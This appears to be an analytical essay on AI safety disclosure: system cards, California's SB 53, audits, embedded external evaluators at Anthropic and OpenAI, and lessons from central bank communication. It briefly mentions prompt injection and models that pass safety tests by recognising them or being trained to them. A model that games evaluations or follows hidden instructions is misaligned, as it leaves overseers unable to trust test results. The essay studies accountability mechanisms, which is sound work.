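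Most AI disclosures fall somewhere between proof and claims that a developer could make falsely without consequence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models this middle ground, where people can lie but lying has drawbacks for them. In the model, speakers exaggerate, and several types of speaker make the same most favourable claim, so listeners cannot tell those speakers apart. How much listeners learn overall depends on how large the drawbacks of lying are. If AI developers behave similarly, readers should learn more from a specific test result that an outsider could show to be false than from a vague assurance.

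### The GPT-4 system card as a signal

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied these ideas to AI companies. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it fails to follow through. This differs slightly from Spence's idea, because the loss comes from breaking a promise and need not depend on what kind of firm made it.

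The study describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink money into something at the start, such as testing facilities. It can take on continuing costs, such as regular verification of its systems. Or it can pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into interpretable models.

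Imbrie and his co-authors judged that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had welcomed OpenAI's system card for the model. They thought the card had been less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had not published safety testing for it in comparable detail. The chatbot's popularity alarmed competitors, and some sped up or bypassed their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a fast track for approving products.

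The study compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting. A developer that cared mainly about growth would have found the delay harder to copy than a system card, so in Spence's terms the delay was the better signal of responsibility.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the study. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded her for it, according to a New York Times report quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI The Battle of the Board* (2023). "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," Altman wrote, noting that a federal agency was investigating the company. Toner defended the study as academic analysis. Her board seat gave her an unusually close view of OpenAI but also put her in the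 middle of a dispute over how to run it. Altman's reaction suggests that OpenAI cared what outsiders thought of its safety record, which both supporters and critics of disclosure would expect.

OpenAI published the GPT-4 card in March 2023, when the format was new and no law required it, so readers could take its publication as a sign of responsibility. System cards were still voluntary in April 2025, but readers had come to expect them. TechCrunch (2025) faulted OpenAI for launching its deep research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card. Now that California requires the information, a developer can stand out for failing to publish a card but no longer for publishing one.

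The law has made it riskier to lie in a card, but it has done little to discourage developers from publishing one that is accurate but uninformative. Developers who want to show that they are careful now have to go beyond the legal minimum, for example by delaying a product, reporting an embarrassing result in detail, or letting outsiders test a model and publish what they find.

### Seeing without knowing, ritual audits and displayed rules

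Honest disclosure can also fail to give people any control over what they read about. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the belief that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Their ten limits of transparency include that information does not help people who have no power to act on it, and that an organisation can bury important facts in a mass of less important ones.

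The system card for two of Anthropic's 2026 models shows how a disclosure can bury facts. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises the company for reporting some declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The model had also become worse at handling users at risk of self-harm. The Simula researchers noticed comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

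Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but specialists had to pick out the declines and explain them. In *Transparent to whom* (2018), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman similarly argued that no algorithm can be held to account without a critical audience.

Expert scrutiny has its own weaknesses. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. He argued that auditors were increasingly checking an organisation's internal control systems instead of the quality of its work, partly because the systems were easier to check. These audits, which he called rituals of verification, reassured outsiders whether or not the work was good, and organisations began to arrange their activities to suit the auditors.

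When Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028, auditors could likewise confirm that staff ran every test in the developer's framework and that the right committee approved the results, without asking whether those tests would reveal that a model is dangerous. This is only a possibility, since the audits have not begun, and auditors with access to unredacted documents may well catch a developer that skips a test. But an audit that checks only whether procedures were followed, the kind Power warned about, would be the easiest to carry out.

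In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations may create departments and procedures that have little to do with their work because society expects them to, and because conforming brings money and support. If the official rules would get in the way of the work, managers let practice differ from the rules and avoid examining the difference too closely.

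Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. OpenAI released o1 with a system card, as people expected. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz pointed out that some of the card's results came from a different version of the model. He asked OpenAI which parts applied to the released version, and two days later he had received no substantive answer. There may be an innocent explanation, since testing takes time and engineers keep changing a model until its release, but customers still received some safety results for a version they were not using.

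The British philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether openness makes institutions more trustworthy. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she observed that public bodies had become far more open, yet the public did not appear to trust them more. She thought that deception damaged trust more than secrecy did, and that openness did little to prevent deception. Openness could even encourage evasion, because people choose their words more carefully when they know the public will read them. For example, an AI tester who expects journalists to read every line might write that the team found no evidence of a problem and leave out that it ran out of time to look. O'Neill wanted people to be able to judge whom to trust, which requires information they can check.

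### Why a developer might abandon its own policy

In 2024 Hermle and Leicht, two writers on AI policy, predicted that AI companies would drop their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that training the most capable models costs so much that only large technology companies and other major investors can fund it. These backers expect a return and can take their money and computing power elsewhere. A developer that repeatedly put safety ahead of profit would lose their support and fall behind, so the companies that remain at the frontier must act like any other profit-seeking firm, whatever their founders intended. As evidence, they cited the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power.

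They also thought that nobody outside the companies could enforce the policies. Meta had not published a safety policy at the time, and they thought this had harmed neither its business nor its public standing. In their view, safety policies could even benefit companies by making legislators less inclined to impose stricter rules.

Anthropic has since dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, which fits the prediction. But Meta now has a safety framework, so the pressure to publish one was stronger than Hermle and Leicht supposed. They also accepted that safety and profit often go together because customers want reliable products, so their argument applies only where the two conflict. They wrote before SB 53 made the frameworks binding, although a company can still legally drop a burdensome promise by revising its framework.

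Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give two further reasons to expect promises about AI to weaken. They ask whether the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same difficulties arise for companies. First, the temptation to break a promise may grow as AI becomes more powerful. In the earlier example, a loss of 8 deters a developer that stands to gain 5, but not one that could gain 50 by releasing a model early. Second, the people in charge may leave or change their minds. A costly signal from 2023 may have accurately revealed the intentions of that year's managers but be a poor guide to what the company will do now.

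### How a signal can still bind

Even when companies publish mainly for appearances, others can hold them to what they wrote. Before the 2023 AI summit in Britain, OpenAI called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. TechCrunch quoted that phrase in a 2025 article on gaps in safety reporting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the reporter that no law required such reports at the time, but the reporter could still measure OpenAI against its own statement.

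Published claims are also useful to courts and employees. Under SB 53, a claim a company wrote to impress customers may become evidence against it. An employee who sees a test result that contradicts a system card can report a possible breach of the law to officials, or leak the result to a journalist, who can easily explain why it matters. Staff who want more caution can also cite the policy to their managers, which is probably more persuasive than their opinion alone.

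But only specific claims bind a developer in this way. A promise to run a named test before every release is much easier to check than a promise to take appropriate precautions, and the threat of legal action gives companies a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Critics also need to know what the current promise is, but in *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found that 64 percent of material changes to safety frameworks were not fully identified in the developers' own accounts of the revisions.

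### Telling signalling from accountability

A developer could publish the same document for either purpose, so the evidence has to come from the developer's behaviour, including which facts it leaves out. Zhu notes that if companies keep their displayed rules separate from their work, as Meyer and Rowan described, unfavourable changes to a framework should be harder to spot than favourable ones. Omissions could also be accidental. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, found that specialists in a large organisation each see only part of what it is doing. If that is why developers fail to mention changes, they should overlook improvements about as often as weakened promises.

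If disclosure holds developers to account, some alarming results should lead them to delay releases, strengthen safeguards or withdraw products, even when doing so costs money. If a company repeatedly publishes alarming results and never changes its plans, readers have good reason to think that the disclosure is for show. The timing of a change also matters, because a company may claim that it added a safeguard in response to criticism when it had already planned to add it.

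Readers can also check whether a card lets them follow the developer's reasoning. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests that an outsider should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the measures that reduce the risk, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement. An outsider who notices the gap should be able to get an answer about it, but Mowshowitz could not when he asked about o1.

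Developers' attitudes to stronger checks are more ambiguous evidence of responsibility. In Spence's model, a careful developer gains from a check that a careless one would fail, so a developer that resists every such check gives readers some reason to suspect it is careless. But it might resist because it is worried about security or delays, and a large company might support expensive checks because smaller rivals could not afford them. A developer would give stronger evidence of responsibility by accepting a check that could stop one of its own products and then publishing the result when the product failed.

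## The case that disclosure needs outside checks and penalties

Supporters of a third view argue that publication is useful only if someone independent can check what a developer publishes and someone with power can act on the result. They agree that outsiders need information about AI models, but they share the sceptics' suspicion that developers present themselves too favourably. They differ over who should write the standards and how soon governments should be able to block a model.

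### Who should write the rules

California's approach is the most cautious. SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the Carnegie guide, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning as an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to publish their practices and evidence lets legislators learn more before writing stricter laws. The Carnegie group accepts that SB 53 is only a first step and says that California must get better at evaluating models. But if nobody can check what companies report in the meantime, the evidence for the next law will be less reliable.

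The Midas Project, a watchdog that has accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, thinks checks alone will not be enough. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues on the group's behalf that an audit achieves little if the company has written itself an easy standard. The main example is Anthropic, which published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

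In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger rules. He said the company had earlier favoured transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, had settled whether the risks were real.

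Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would create a similar power to block models, though none is law.

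Anthropic published a more detailed framework under the same title. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks and system cards, but they would have to publish regular reports on their overall risk, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of those reports. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. A fine of 3 percent of that revenue, the European maximum, would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Like SB 53, the plan covers only catastrophic risks.

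### The comparison with company accounts

Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit organisation with technical expertise, writes the rules for company accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Independent auditors check each public company's accounts against the rules, and the commission can take a company to court for publishing false accounts.

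| Task | Company accounts | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | An independent board | The developer | The developer, with outside standards for evaluators |
| Checking the disclosure | An independent auditor | No required outside check | An independent evaluator |
| Acting on the result | A federal regulator and the courts | The Attorney General and the courts | A government able to fine developers and block models |

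Even Anthropic's plan leaves the developer to write its own framework, although an evaluator could publicly criticise a weak one.

The comparison depends on experts knowing how to measure what they are checking. Accountants have detailed rules for valuing a factory or an unpaid bill. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that no similar rules exist for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to pass those tests. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" when companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove.

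### How an outside check works

A developer can make its claims easier to check by writing a safety case. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and offer test results as evidence. An assessor could object that the claim ignores people with some training, that the testers gave up too soon, or that the model did badly only because it recognised the test.

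A review by METR (2026) shows how an assessor can change a disclosure. In February, Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that danger. METR then reviewed a revised version and said it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report. It published both reviews with an account of the differences, so readers could see what Anthropic had needed to fix.

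Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public can. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. Apollo therefore wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

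### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work alongside staff in some banks. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic cannot veto the six-member team's conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can, however, require the team to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI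 Tools* (2026).

In November, OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can publish, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information or delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

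| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
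| What the company may have removed | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Who pays | Donors fund METR; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

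METR's job at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some of what it learns but report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

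The restriction on Transluce could matter a great deal because its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but can tell the public only about released ones. If they find something alarming in the unreleased model, the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on it without the public finding out. Under a separate restriction, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor working in the building will probably learn a lot from conversation, so this rule gives OpenAI some control over one of the main benefits of being there.

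Both assessors can at least tell readers when such limits affect their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will also list the access it asked for and did not get. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused a request can be more sceptical of a reassuring result, which is the kind of suspicion Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires.

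METR has already used a similar right at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing what was redacted.

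In a companion review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have learned of this disagreement from Anthropic's report alone, so the review was informative even with the redactions.

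Redactions were less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it noted. Deeper access may help assessors reach better conclusions, but it also shows them more trade secrets, so they may be able to publish less of the evidence.

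### Tests that outsiders can replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed tests that outsiders can replay. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has also said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An outsider would need the questions, the scoring method and the same version of the model to repeat a test exactly. If a university laboratory then got a very different score from the developer's, anyone could ask why. AI disclosure would then be closer to Grossman's example of a box of apples, where the buyer could open the box and count them.

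Some tests are unsuitable for replaying. A developer could train its next model on the published questions, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus might help someone make one. Replaying would work better for checking whether a chatbot gives false medical advice or treats groups of people differently. These checks are also closer to what most users want to know, and a newspaper or consumer group could commission them without placing staff inside the company.

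### Whether the assessors are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that if accountants' independence rules applied to METR's staff, METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw, because those rules would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

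METR's finances partly address doubts about its independence. It relies on donations and says it will disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It may therefore be more independent financially than a company's auditors, who depend on fees from the company they check. Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a body to inspect auditors. METR's critical reviews are also some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic. But METR still depends on AI companies for access, and nobody can require Anthropic to act on an unfavorable report.

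A law could fix some of this by guaranteeing assessors' access and stopping developers from choosing lenient assessors, but it could not quickly create more experts. Most people who understand these models well enough to assess them have worked for a developer, might like to, or know somebody who works for one. One contributor listed in the Carnegie guide has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is now at OpenAI.

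Ball has argued that SB 53 is better because it does not prescribe standards. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks that AI changes too fast for policymakers to know the best rules and that technologists should lead. A legislature that wrote detailed tests in 2023 would probably have chosen ones that today's models pass easily or recognise as tests. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical standards but thinks companies have shown that they should not either.

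Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a compromise called regulatory markets, which Amodei also mentions as an option. The government would set the outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private bodies to compete over how to achieve it. These bodies could update their tests without waiting for a new law. But developers might choose the most lenient body, so the government would still need enough expertise to notice if one approved unsafe models.

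Even a fully independent assessor would leave most people relying on an expert they cannot judge. Someone who does not understand Anthropic's account of automated research is unlikely to understand METR's review of it. People also rely on the statisticians who calculate inflation, but the public has had decades to see whether official figures roughly match the prices they pay. AI assessors have almost no such record. For now, a lay reader can ask who pays the assessor, whether it has ever published something the developer disliked, and whether the developer then changed anything.

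## Whether the public hears and understands central banks

In *Central Bank Communication with the General Public*, Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research on how central banks explain themselves to ordinary people. They saw "some promise" in the effort, "but many challenges along the way". Alan Blinder is a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and his co-authors have all worked for central banks, so they had no obvious motive to be pessimistic. Blinder had predicted in 2018 that central banks would keep trying to reach the public and would mostly fail. In the 2022 version of the survey, he and his colleagues judged that the prediction had been more right than wrong so far.

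An explanation can fail at four stages. It may never reach people, they may misunderstand it, it may not change their beliefs, or they may change their minds for a few weeks and then forget it. A system card written for the public could fail at the same stages.

### Reaching people

Most consumer surveys are monthly, so they cannot separate the effect of a central bank's announcement from the effects of other events that month. Lamla and Vinogradov (2019), in *Central Bank Announcements*, avoided this problem by surveying Americans in the two days before and the two days after each of twelve Federal Reserve press conferences between December 2015 and June 2018. They surveyed different people each time and collected more than 15,000 responses.

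About 30 percent of people had heard some news about the Federal Reserve in the week before a press conference, and about 40 percent had heard some just afterwards. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates at seven of the twelve meetings studied, yet most people heard nothing. Some of those who had heard something knew only that a decision was due. In later work on Britain, the same researchers found that the share of people who had heard news rose by 20 percentage points after Bank of England announcements. They also found that American announcements without a press conference did not change how many people heard the news.

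Larger policy changes have not reached the public any better. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would aim for average inflation of 2 percent, which would let it tolerate faster price rises after a period of low inflation. In *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2020) tracked the response with a daily survey of American households. The share who had heard anything about monetary policy rose very slightly, then began to fall within a few days. People who had heard the news were no better at identifying the new strategy than those who had not. When the European Central Bank changed its inflation target in 2021, most households in the euro area heard nothing about the bank in the next two months, and many who did could not remember what they had heard.

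A memorable sentence from a well-known person can reach far more people. In July 2012, when investors feared that several countries would have to leave the euro, Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. Ehrmann and Wabitsch (2021), in *Central bank communication with non-experts*, studied Twitter traffic about the bank and found that non-experts tweeted more than usual for a long time after the speech. But tweets about Draghi also became more subjective and expressed stronger views. In general, users were more likely to share a tweet about the bank if it was less factual, although the discussion tended to become more factual after the bank made an announcement.

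The Bank of England has put unusual effort into Twitter. Kansoy and Mundy collected 3.13 million tweets from 2007 to 2022, nearly all of which mentioned the Bank, including almost 10,000 from its own account. The Bank's most popular tweet, which revealed that the mathematician Alan Turing would appear on the new £50 note, drew about 35,000 likes, shares and replies, more than 1,000 times the Bank's average. Three of the next four most popular were about the same banknote. Tweets on the days of interest rate decisions got nearly four times as many shares as ordinary ones, but no tweet about monetary policy was close to as popular as the Turing announcement.

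Some other accounts drew much more reaction to news about the Bank than the Bank did itself.

| Account | Tweets about the Bank | Total reactions | Average per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 9,952 | 321,164 | 32 |
| Richard Murphy, accountant and campaigner | 755 | 374,964 | 497 |
| BBC Breaking News | 140 | 147,275 | 1,052 |
| Robert Peston, television journalist | 249 | 71,381 | 287 |
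| Ed Conway, Sky News economics editor | 1,345 | 71,531 | 53 |

These are among the ten most influential accounts that Kansoy and Mundy found, so they show what a successful intermediary can do rather than what is typical. The median tweet in the collection got no reaction. Twitter users also differ from the general population, and someone can like a picture of a banknote without learning anything about interest rates. Still, the table gives some support to the view that AI disclosures will reach the public through journalists and campaigners.

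Television and newspapers matter more than any of these accounts. In a May 2021 survey of euro area households, people most often said they had heard of the European Central Bank on television or in the printed press. Few named its website.

### Why ignoring a central bank can be sensible

Many of the people who hear nothing from central banks may have reasonably decided that listening is not worth the trouble. Economists call this rational inattention, an idea Christopher Sims set out in a 2003 paper. People can take in only a limited amount of information, so they follow a subject if doing so would improve their decisions enough to justify the time and effort.

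Suppose a family is deciding whether to buy a £500 washing machine now or in a year. It expects prices to rise by 4 percent over that year, but they will actually rise by 2 percent. The family therefore overestimates the later price by £10, which hardly justifies an evening of reading a central bank's inflation report. A company with a wage bill of £30 million that raised pay in line with the same mistaken forecast would spend £600,000 more than it needed to, so it has a good reason to read the report.

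Blinder and colleagues cite several findings that fit this account. Managers in New Zealand know more about inflation if their firms face more competition or are about to change their prices. In Britain, where inflation had been low for years, nearly 20 percent of households answered "no idea" by 2019 when asked about inflation over the next year, up from around 10 percent in the early 2000s. When prices began to climb quickly in 2021, Google searches for "inflation" jumped in Germany, Canada and the United States. A central bank that keeps inflation low therefore gives people less reason to listen to it.

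However, people can sensibly ignore something only if they have a fair idea of what they are missing. Someone who does not know that the central bank influences mortgage payments will see no reason to follow the news about it, and so may never find out. Households pay less attention when they do not understand the central bank's goals or how its policies affect them. Better explanations could correct this kind of inattention, but they would do little for families that understand the subject and have correctly judged that they can ignore it.

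Most people have even less to gain from reading a system card, since avoiding a dangerous model does not protect them from others who use it. Public attention to AI safety may therefore stay low until an accident makes the subject urgent, as attention to inflation did until prices rose.

### What a readability score measures

Central banks can make listening less costly by writing more simply. Researchers usually judge how well they are doing with a readability score, most often the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of education a reader needs. Ferrara and Angino (2021), in *Does clarity make central banks more engaging?*, give the formula:

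grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A report that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a grade level of 9.75 + 20.06 − 15.59, or about 14.2, so a reader needs some college education. The grade level falls to 9.3 if the writers split every sentence in half, or to 10.7 if they keep the long sentences but use shorter words that average 1.4 syllables.

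Ferrara and Angino calculated an average reading grade level of 14.4 for the speeches that senior European Central Bank officials gave between 1999 and 2019. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, and Michael McMahon of Oxford University estimated in 2018 that typical central bank publications score between 14 and 18. Language at that level is too difficult for roughly 90 percent of the public. It may also put off journalists, since the media covered the European Central Bank more when its speeches and press conferences were easier to read, even after Ferrara and Angino controlled for the speeches' topics.

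The score doesn't measure meaning. "The repo rate is up. The yield curve is flat." has a grade level below zero, but few people outside finance could explain either sentence. Shuffling the words within every sentence of a report would not change its score. The formula also penalises long words that everybody knows, such as "supermarket". The rival Gunning Fog index partly deals with this by counting only words of three or more syllables and leaving out names and familiar words.

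These scores are still useful for rough comparisons. When researchers asked people which passages of political text were hard to read, an older Flesch test based on the same two ratios predicted 72 percent of their judgements. But a writer can improve a score by deleting a qualification, which leaves the reader knowing less.

### What people understand

Surveys of what the public understands about central banks have had discouraging results. In 2009, Dutch households were given eleven true-or-false statements about the European Central Bank's main objective, and on average they got fewer than five right. Random guessing would have averaged five and a half, so many people must have held mistaken beliefs or declined to guess. In another survey, only 6 percent of Germans correctly answered three simple multiple-choice questions about the European Central Bank.

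Knowing how monetary policy works is harder still. Central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation down, but American households tend to think that higher rates push inflation up. The researchers who found this suggest that people expect bad things to happen together, so a person who hears about higher interest rates predicts higher prices too. Someone who believes this could hear about a rate rise, remember it correctly and still draw the opposite conclusion from the one the central bank intended.

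The Bank of England added simple summaries and graphics to its Inflation Report in November 2017. Haldane and McMahon tested the new approach on members of the public and on master's students at Oxford. Participants forecast inflation, unemployment and interest rates over the next two years, read either the traditional or the simplified summary of the Bank's latest decision, and could then revise their forecasts. Those who read the simplified version understood more, and their inflation expectations moved closer to the Bank's forecast. Visits to the Bank's website rose substantially after the launch, mainly because of the new material.

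Haldane and McMahon could not tell which part of the redesign had helped. David Bholat and three co-authors tested this in 2019 with three large online experiments comparing versions of the Inflation Report's summary. People understood the Bank's visual summary better than the standard text, and the simpler wording contributed more to this than the pictures did. Readers also understood more when the summary related the economy to their own lives. One version explained the fall in the pound after the 2016 Brexit vote through the cost of a holiday abroad.

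Kansoy and Mundy found that the Bank's tweets with videos got about 18 times as many likes as similar tweets without pictures or video, though the Bank tends to save its videos for important news. Simpler wording had a smaller effect. Tweets that scored ten points higher on the 100-point Flesch scale of reading ease got about 17 percent more likes. A press office that measured its success in likes would therefore make more videos, but Bholat's experiments suggest that rewriting the text would do more for public understanding.

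In *The 3 Es of Central Bank Communication with the Public*, Haldane, Macaulay and McMahon used a theoretical model to show that simple messages to a wide audience can leave people worse off unless the central bank also explains its reasoning, engages with people and educates them. For example, a forecast is easier to follow if it leaves out the uncertainty, but people may then take it as a promise.

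News and social media do not reliably help the public understand central banks. People who follow television and newspapers know more about monetary policy than those who don't, but Dutch people who more often got their information from popular newspapers made slightly larger errors about the current inflation rate. Kansoy and Mundy describe a similar result for the Bank of England, from a later study by Lamla and Vinogradov. Twitter helped spread the Bank's news, but people who followed it there tended to overestimate inflation and interest rates and were too confident in their answers.

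### Changing beliefs

Lamla and Vinogradov surveyed people before and after the Federal Reserve's press conferences and found no measurable change in what the public as a whole believed about inflation or interest rates. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and financial literacy, people who had heard the news expected inflation to be about a quarter of a percentage point lower than others did. They were also more likely to feel sure of their estimate of future interest rates (about 41 percent, compared with 28 percent of the rest). But people who follow economic news may have had different beliefs to begin with.

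An experiment avoids this difficulty by choosing at random who gets the information. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, ran one with nearly 20,000 Americans whose shopping the research company Nielsen was already tracking. Everyone first said what inflation they expected. The researchers then gave most of them one of eight pieces of information and asked again. Some people saw a single figure, such as recent inflation or the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. Others read the full statement from the Fed's latest rate-setting meeting, or a *USA Today* article about the meeting.

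| What people read | Fall in the inflation they expected |
|---|---|
| One figure: recent inflation, the target or the official forecast | 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points |
| The committee's full statement | About 1.2 percentage points |
| A *USA Today* article about the same meeting | About half as much |

Expectations fell because most people had started with a figure that was too high. The full statement, though long and technical, worked about as well as a single number. Readers may have just picked out the 2 percent target, in which case the rest of the text added nothing for them. Whether readers come away with the right headline may therefore be a poor test of a long disclosure.

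The weak effect of the newspaper article is more surprising, because a journalist had written it for the general public and it was much easier to read than the statement. Coibion and colleagues think that people discounted it because of its source. A second newspaper article had a similar effect. In separate questions, respondents rated newspapers as less credible than social media or their own friends and family. People with lower incomes and less education discounted the article most, although they responded to the official statement much as everyone else did. The article and the statement also differed in content, so the experiment can't establish that the source was the reason. But if Coibion and colleagues are right, a journalist who explains a system card well may still fail to persuade many readers, including some of those who most need the help.

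None of these effects lasted. After three months, people who had seen the simple figures had moved more than halfway back towards the expectations of those who had received no information, and after six months the difference had gone. The effects of the target and the forecast lasted slightly longer than those of the figure for past inflation. Past inflation goes out of date, but the target was still 2 percent six months later, so people seem to have forgotten it or stopped relying on it. Coibion and colleagues concluded that central banks have to repeat themselves, whereas developers publish a system card once, when they release a model.

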